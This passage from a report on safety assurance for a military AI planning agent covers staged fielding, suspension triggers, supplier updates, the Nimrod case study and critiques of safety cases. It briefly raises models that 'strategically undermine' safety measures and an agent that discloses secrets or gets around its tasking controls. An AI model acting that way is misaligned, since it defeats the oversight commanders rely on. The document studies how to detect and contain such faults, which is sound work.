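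The length of the approval period needs its own justification. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were concerned that it relied on the model lacking abilities that developers were actively improving, including awareness of its own situation. They wanted the case to explain what behaviour would make it invalid. The headquarters could likewise decide in advance that one confirmed disclosure, or a single way around the tasking system, would end the approval before 30 June.

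### Staged fielding and suspension

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* treats the decision to field an agent as a continuing one. The headquarters could therefore introduce the planning agent in stages, which would also serve as fallback modes:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | Reason to move back to this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
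| 1. Shadow use | It reads live reports but sends nothing. | The enforcement checks work and the R1 trials are clean. | A disclosure, or a way around an enforcement point |
| 2. Full review | Officers review all 200 summaries and 60 requests. | Officers catch enough inserted faults. | A new model, or an unexplained change in behaviour |
| 3. Narrow use | It sends summaries from the eight sources and arranges rear-area deliveries. | Enough trials support the grading claim. | Doubt about the grading |
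| 4. Wider use | The consequence score decides which requests need approval. | None; the case still expires. | Not applicable |

At three minutes an item, full review takes about 13 officer-hours a day, so the headquarters could not sustain it for long without extra staff. But if it skipped this stage, its officers would review only some of the agent's real requests from the start.

The duty officer should be able to move the agent back a stage immediately, without asking the risk owner. Only the risk owner should be able to move it up again. This would probably cause some unnecessary suspensions, but these usually do less harm than leaving a faulty agent running while staff look for a senior officer.

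Teams also need to plan how to stop the agent. JSP 936 requires them to halt a system with unacceptable ethical risks "in a safe manner". If the agent stopped between two linked requests, it might recall one drone without sending its replacement. The tasking system should therefore show the duty officer any linked requests left incomplete.

Somebody also has to do the agent's work during a suspension. If a person needs 15 minutes to write a summary, the daily 200 would take 50 hours, which requires at least five officers working 12-hour shifts. A more realistic plan might list the 40 summaries the allies need most, which would take ten hours to write, and have officers practise writing them.

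How much to suspend depends on what people know about the fault. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets because of the patterns on traditional clothing, although the commanders know only that the errors involve local civilians. They could reasonably stop using the drones or keep them away from areas with local civilians. It would be unreasonable to check only for distinctive clothing, because nobody has confirmed that the clothing is the cause. Similarly, if two disclosures both mentioned ships, the headquarters should not limit the suspension to summaries about ships until engineers had found out why the disclosures happened.

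Kwik also stresses that units need to share such reports with one another. If five headquarters each see one strange error, each may think it was an accident, but together they would recognise a pattern.

### Dynamic safety cases

According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for an approach that maintains assurance throughout a system's life. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal possible violations of the case's claims. For R2.3, one indicator might be the share of inserted faults that officers refuse each month.

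Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect these indicators to the risk calculation behind a case. Using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, they derive indicators from the safeguards its case relies on and revise the estimated risk as measurements arrive. They also define what it means for a set of indicators to be consistent with the case, which should prevent a team from collecting data irrelevant to its claims.

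Lee and colleagues offer a related template for AI systems that keep changing. It requires a comparison of each new version with the previous one, and dated evidence that staff can trace to a particular version. This suits R1.2 as long as the team also checks the absolute limit, because ten updates that each look only slightly worse than the last could together double the disclosure rate.

The research still leaves much of the work to the headquarters. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards but do not connect requirements, simulations and live data to an assurance case that an auditor could use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and that changes may come too fast for people to update the case by hand.

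Automation should therefore have a limited role in maintaining the case. Software could mark R1.2 as expired when the model's version number changes, or R1.1 when a source not on the list appears, but it should not renew either claim. A language model that wrongly closed a defeater could keep an unsafe agent in service, whereas a mistaken expiry would only cause extra work.

### Current practice and supplier updates

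British policy imposes many of the necessary duties. JSP 936 requires monitoring, and it requires staff to test both old and new behaviour after an update. The Defence AI Centre's handbook also covers a system's whole life, as Burges Salmon explains, so the obligations continue after delivery.

The Ministry of Defence has a pilot facility called the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions before purchase. CSIS reports that there is not yet a defined way to use the results in monitoring after deployment. CSIS recommends using them as a baseline, so that a change from that baseline in service would trigger a new evaluation. It also wants contracts to set the triggers for retraining in advance and name the person who decides.

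CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on fresh data for the same kind of work. New architectures, new uses and changes in risk would count as material and require fuller review. The distinction is practical, since a full review after every update could leave troops with old software. But applying it to R1 without checking which claims depend on the model would be unsafe. Even routine retraining could change what a language model reveals, so R1.2 would need new tests, while R2.1 would not.

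The supplier may replace the model before those tests are finished. If it did so every 90 days, the headquarters could collect only 18,000 live summaries from each version. Even if all were clean, they would support a limit of one in 6,000, not one in 10,000. The team would have to run extra trials before each change or keep the old model for longer.

Keeping the old model also has drawbacks, because the headquarters would wait longer for security fixes and improvements, and the supplier might eventually stop supporting it. CSIS recommends a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service. It also recommends placing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data with a neutral third party, so that the ministry could recover them if the supplier failed or refused access. The headquarters could then keep using the version it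 had tested, but its staff would still need the skills and computers to run it.

Suppliers may also want to keep parts of their evidence secret. Adler and Klaes propose a single case to which the supplier, manufacturer and operator all contribute. The supplier could hide the details of its part to protect its intellectual property, although they recognise that this conflicts with safety review. The headquarters could accept a hidden part if it had tested the relevant behaviour itself. But if R1.2 relied on the supplier's private test results, the risk owner would have to find an independent reviewer with access to them or exclude that use from the approval.

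## Do assurance cases improve safety or create false confidence?

The planning agent's case has evidence for almost every claim, but it could still miss the most important fault. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft to a fire hazard that its safety case had listed but nobody had properly assessed. Critics argue that safety cases invite this kind of failure, and supporters reply that better ways of writing and reviewing them can prevent it, but neither side has much data.

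### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Enemy forces near the crash site cut the first investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. According to the review's executive summary, there was still no doubt that a duct carrying very hot air ignited the fire. The fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling. Designers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected another unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

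The Nimrod safety case should have exposed this danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

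When BAE handed over its part in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was among them. The review found that BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

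Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The criticism of the safety case does not depend on where the fuel came from, which is the remaining uncertainty.

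### Why nobody caught the mistake

The people writing the case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence, because under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 years without such a fire gives only an even chance of another 30, even if the aircraft does not change as it ages. The planning agent's staff could make the same mistake when its approval comes up for renewal, if they treat six months without a known disclosure as proof that R1 holds.

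Much of the work was also paperwork for its own sake. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes military safety cases that consultants padded to justify their invoices. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the term "Paperwork Culture" for organisations whose staff write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe. At the headquarters, the officers who used to write the coalition summaries probably know which reports often carry the wrong caveat. A consultant who never spoke to them could write a long section on labels without covering those errors.

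Reviewers can fall into the same habit. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. An auditor could confirm that every claim about the planning agent has evidence, an owner and an expiry date, and still not notice that 600 clean trials cannot support a limit of one in 1,000.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for front-line staff, and call them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that they are about managing risk. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) now covers the Nimrod failures and other common traps in a chapter of its safety case manual, *MASSC*.

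### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, doubts that better management is enough. She argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that supports that conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research which suggests that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

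The planning agent's case shows how the bias could work. The team made 60 attempts to pass data between the national and coalition instances, and all failed. If the engineers who built the barrier also chose the attempts, they probably tried the routes they had already thought to block.

This bias also occurs outside safety cases. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied four disasters or safety failures and identified 16 activities, such as tests and reviews, that reassured people without revealing the real danger. Before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, for example, a NASA report gave a 99% probability that one area of the fuel tank would shed no foam. The calculation left out several known foam losses and treated flights with no record as flights with no loss. A later review put the chance of foam loss at about 10%. Foam from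 that area hit Columbia's wing during its launch in 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return. During the flight, managers had asked engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, when they should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe.

Safety cases can make this bias worse because they require the writer to argue only one side. They also put the argument in writing, so an opponent can attack it. If there is no opponent, a safety case can worsen the bias without that check.

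### Borrowed terms and missing limits

Another criticism, made in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025), is that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering without its risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The paper argues that democratic institutions should set such limits after public debate, and that engineers should then show whether a system meets them.

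Critics object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody has already justified. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not "strategically undermine" safety measures, because the developers don't define the phrase or specify an acceptable rate of undermining.

Industrial engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels (SILs). The table below compares the levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list with the planning agent's claims, but only in scale, because R1 concerns secrecy and SILs apply to safety functions.

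| Level | Highest failure rate per use | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Nearest claim for the planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below SIL 1 | Over 10% | Fewer than 29 | Officers miss at most 20% of faulty requests. |
| SIL 1 | 10% | 29 | None |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 299 | The grading trials so far support a limit of 0.5%. |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | The grading claim's target |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 | The limit on disclosures in summaries |

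The table does not specify which level the headquarters needs. The permitted rates in R1 and R2 were illustrative, though they look rigorous. Nobody derived them from the harm that a disclosure or an unapproved action would cause, so the criticism applies to the example system as well as to the AI companies. Parliament could not debate a limit for every headquarters, but ministers could set one for a class of systems, such as all agents that can request weapons, and make risk owners justify their share of it.

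Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. On their view, it would not be enough to show that the agent discloses secrets no more often than the officers did. JSP 936, however, allows comparison with average human performance.

Their evidence comes largely from the wording of company frameworks and from military initiatives, and it supports the claim that important limits are missing. It does not show that a risk owner has approved a particular military system because borrowed terms made the system's evidence look stronger.

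### Making doubts count

Khlaaf and Myers West themselves think that defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an assurance case, long ago addressed the concern about confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0, a stricter approach to building assurance cases, requires teams to search for defeaters and document the search. When someone raises a possible defeater, the team must either show that it is mistaken or change the system or the case. Reviewers can also write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim.

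A countercase against R1 might begin with the labels. Even if all 3,000 that staff checked were correct, one label in 1,000 overall could still be wrong, which could affect about two summaries a day. The proposed limit to eight sources is a reasonable answer.

However, recording a doubt achieves little if nobody has to act on it. BAE had already marked H73 as open in its work on the Nimrod. For the planning agent, each open defeater should automatically remove some permission until the team answers it, just as officers can already approve requests only by day because there have been no night tests.

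Independent challenge is the next safeguard. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore safety case regime, reviewed Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulation relies on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. QinetiQ was formally independent but never clarified its role. The headquarters could test its reviewers by planting five flaws in a copy of the case, such as a test report for the wrong build, and counting how many the reviewers find.

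Fixing numerical limits before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad result. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, pressure tests repeatedly indicated that the well was not sealed. The crew attributed the readings to another effect, changed the test and accepted the result. The well then blew out, killing 11 people. A pass mark existed, as Rae and Alexander point out, but the people running the test could reinterpret it. Someone outside the project should therefore decide whether the planning agent has passed.

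A score for the whole argument, such as "97% confidence in the case", is different from a limit on the system's failure rate. Rushby (2017) notes that two NASA researchers examined 12 proposals for calculating such scores. They found that the methods could give implausible results and needed more validation. A risk owner should not let a high overall score outweigh a specific open defeater.

### Whether cases prevent accidents

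Research cannot yet settle the dispute. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that researchers know little even about how safety experts view the benefits and difficulties of such cases.

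The main studies have these designs:

- **Vectra, 2003.** This consultancy reviewed literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of Britain's safety case regime. It found good support for the view that cases improve the identification and control of hazards, but mixed views on whether they improve safety culture. Wilkinson quotes the study against Leveson, but it concerns perceptions and does not measure accidents.
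- **NASA, 2015 and 2017.** Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in several industries. Their 2017 follow-up examined whether cases work, using published literature and interviews. It collected seven claims, including that cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Habli and colleagues point out that little of that literature was systematic and that the interviewees were reporting on their own practice.
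- **Rae and Alexander, 2017.** The study of four disasters and failures shows how false assurance can arise. It cannot show how often it does, because the researchers chose cases that had gone badly wrong.

None of these studies compares accident rates in similar organisations with and without assurance cases, or tests whether reviewers find more planted flaws with a structured argument than without one. Leveson suggested that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her. But the data he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot show what it changed.

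Properly comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would be very hard. Suppose a type of aircraft has one catastrophic accident every 20 years and safety cases halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 45 fleets with cases and 45 without for 20 years. Habli and colleagues add that managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice. They recommend studying how cases change engineers' decisions and comparing rival explanations of the results.

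Experiments on reviewers would be much cheaper. Researchers could give 40 engineers the same evidence about a fictional agent, presented to half of them as an assurance case and to the other half as a checklist, with ten flaws planted in both versions. The experiment could not show that assurance cases prevent accidents, but it would test whether they help reviewers find flaws, which is one of the main reasons to think they might.

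### Secrecy, urgency and suppliers

Military use makes an assurance case harder to challenge independently. A reviewer cannot fully judge R1 without access to the national-only reports, including those from informants, and allied experts cannot see these. The AI Now Institute warns that company secrecy about models and military secrecy about their use reinforce each other, so outsiders can check neither the models nor how they are used. The headquarters could reduce the problem by having engineers without access to the reports test the tasking system on invented requests, which would leave the few fully cleared reviewers more time for the summaries.

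A language model on the secret network could act as an extra reviewer. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for finding evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for, describing each problem and suggesting a fix. The model might flag that 600 trials are too few. But if it read only the case, it would not detect an email link that the engineers forgot to mention.

Operational urgency puts pressure on the risk owner. In the years before the Nimrod accident, the aircraft flew more missions while their replacement ran late. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*. A commander preparing an operation could similarly press to use the planning agent before the night tests are complete. The risk owner could allow emergency use for 14 days and list the open defeaters on the approval. A senior official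 outside the operation should have to agree to any extension, because repeated extensions can make an exception seem normal.

Another difficulty is that the supplier controls the evidence. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own cases, but no headquarters can recreate the development records of a commercial language model. A headquarters can still write its own argument and decide what each piece of supplier evidence supports. It should also ask for a list of unfinished tests and have somebody read the underlying reports before the handover meeting. The Nimrod team relied too much on what BAE told it at such meetings.

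### Standards and prohibitions

The main alternative to an assurance case is a prescriptive standard, which specifies the work engineers must do. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* explains that standards essentially specify the evidence, whereas a case adds an explicit argument for why that evidence is enough. The aviation software standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software, and Rushby notes that 33 of them require independence. The least demanding level he lists has 26 objectives, five of which require independence.

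Rushby (2016) reported no aircraft incidents caused by mistakes in implementing software under such standards, but several caused by faulty requirements. If the requirements are wrong, engineers can follow every step correctly and still build the wrong system. For example, a filter that catches every national-only label would still let the ship summary through.

Prescriptive certification can create false confidence too. The safety assessment for the Boeing 787's electrical system estimated that a battery cell would vent with smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of one or more such failures in that time would have been less than one in 190,000. Rae and Alexander note that the manufacturer had documented only one test of what happened when a nail pierced a cell, and that later analyses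 relied on that test's conclusion.

Regulators can use different approaches for different systems. Wilkinson points out that Lord Cullen recommended both detailed rules and broader goals after Piper Alpha, and argues that detailed rules suit a fairly uniform fleet, such as American nuclear submarines, better than offshore platforms that differ widely. By the same reasoning, a common standard suits the guard, because many headquarters need similar devices. The summaries need their own assurance case, because they depend on this coalition and its secrets.

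Prohibition is simpler than an assurance case, because nobody has to estimate how often a system will fail at a task it is not allowed to perform. The AI Now Institute argues for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence shows that they are safe enough. This would prevent harm from untested systems, but it would also stop low-risk uses such as scheduling fuel deliveries, where a headquarters could gather evidence and limit the damage from mistakes. Armed forces would also have to withdraw systems they already rely on.

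A narrower prohibition makes more sense for the planning agent. In the invented test results, officers approved 16 of 120 faulty requests, or about 13%. That may be acceptable for drone flights that the headquarters can recall, but not for artillery. The headquarters could therefore block all weapons requests from the agent and have officers write them. Before lifting the ban on the grounds that officers approve at most 1% of faulty weapons requests, the headquarters would need officers to refuse 299 independent, realistic faulty test requests in a row.
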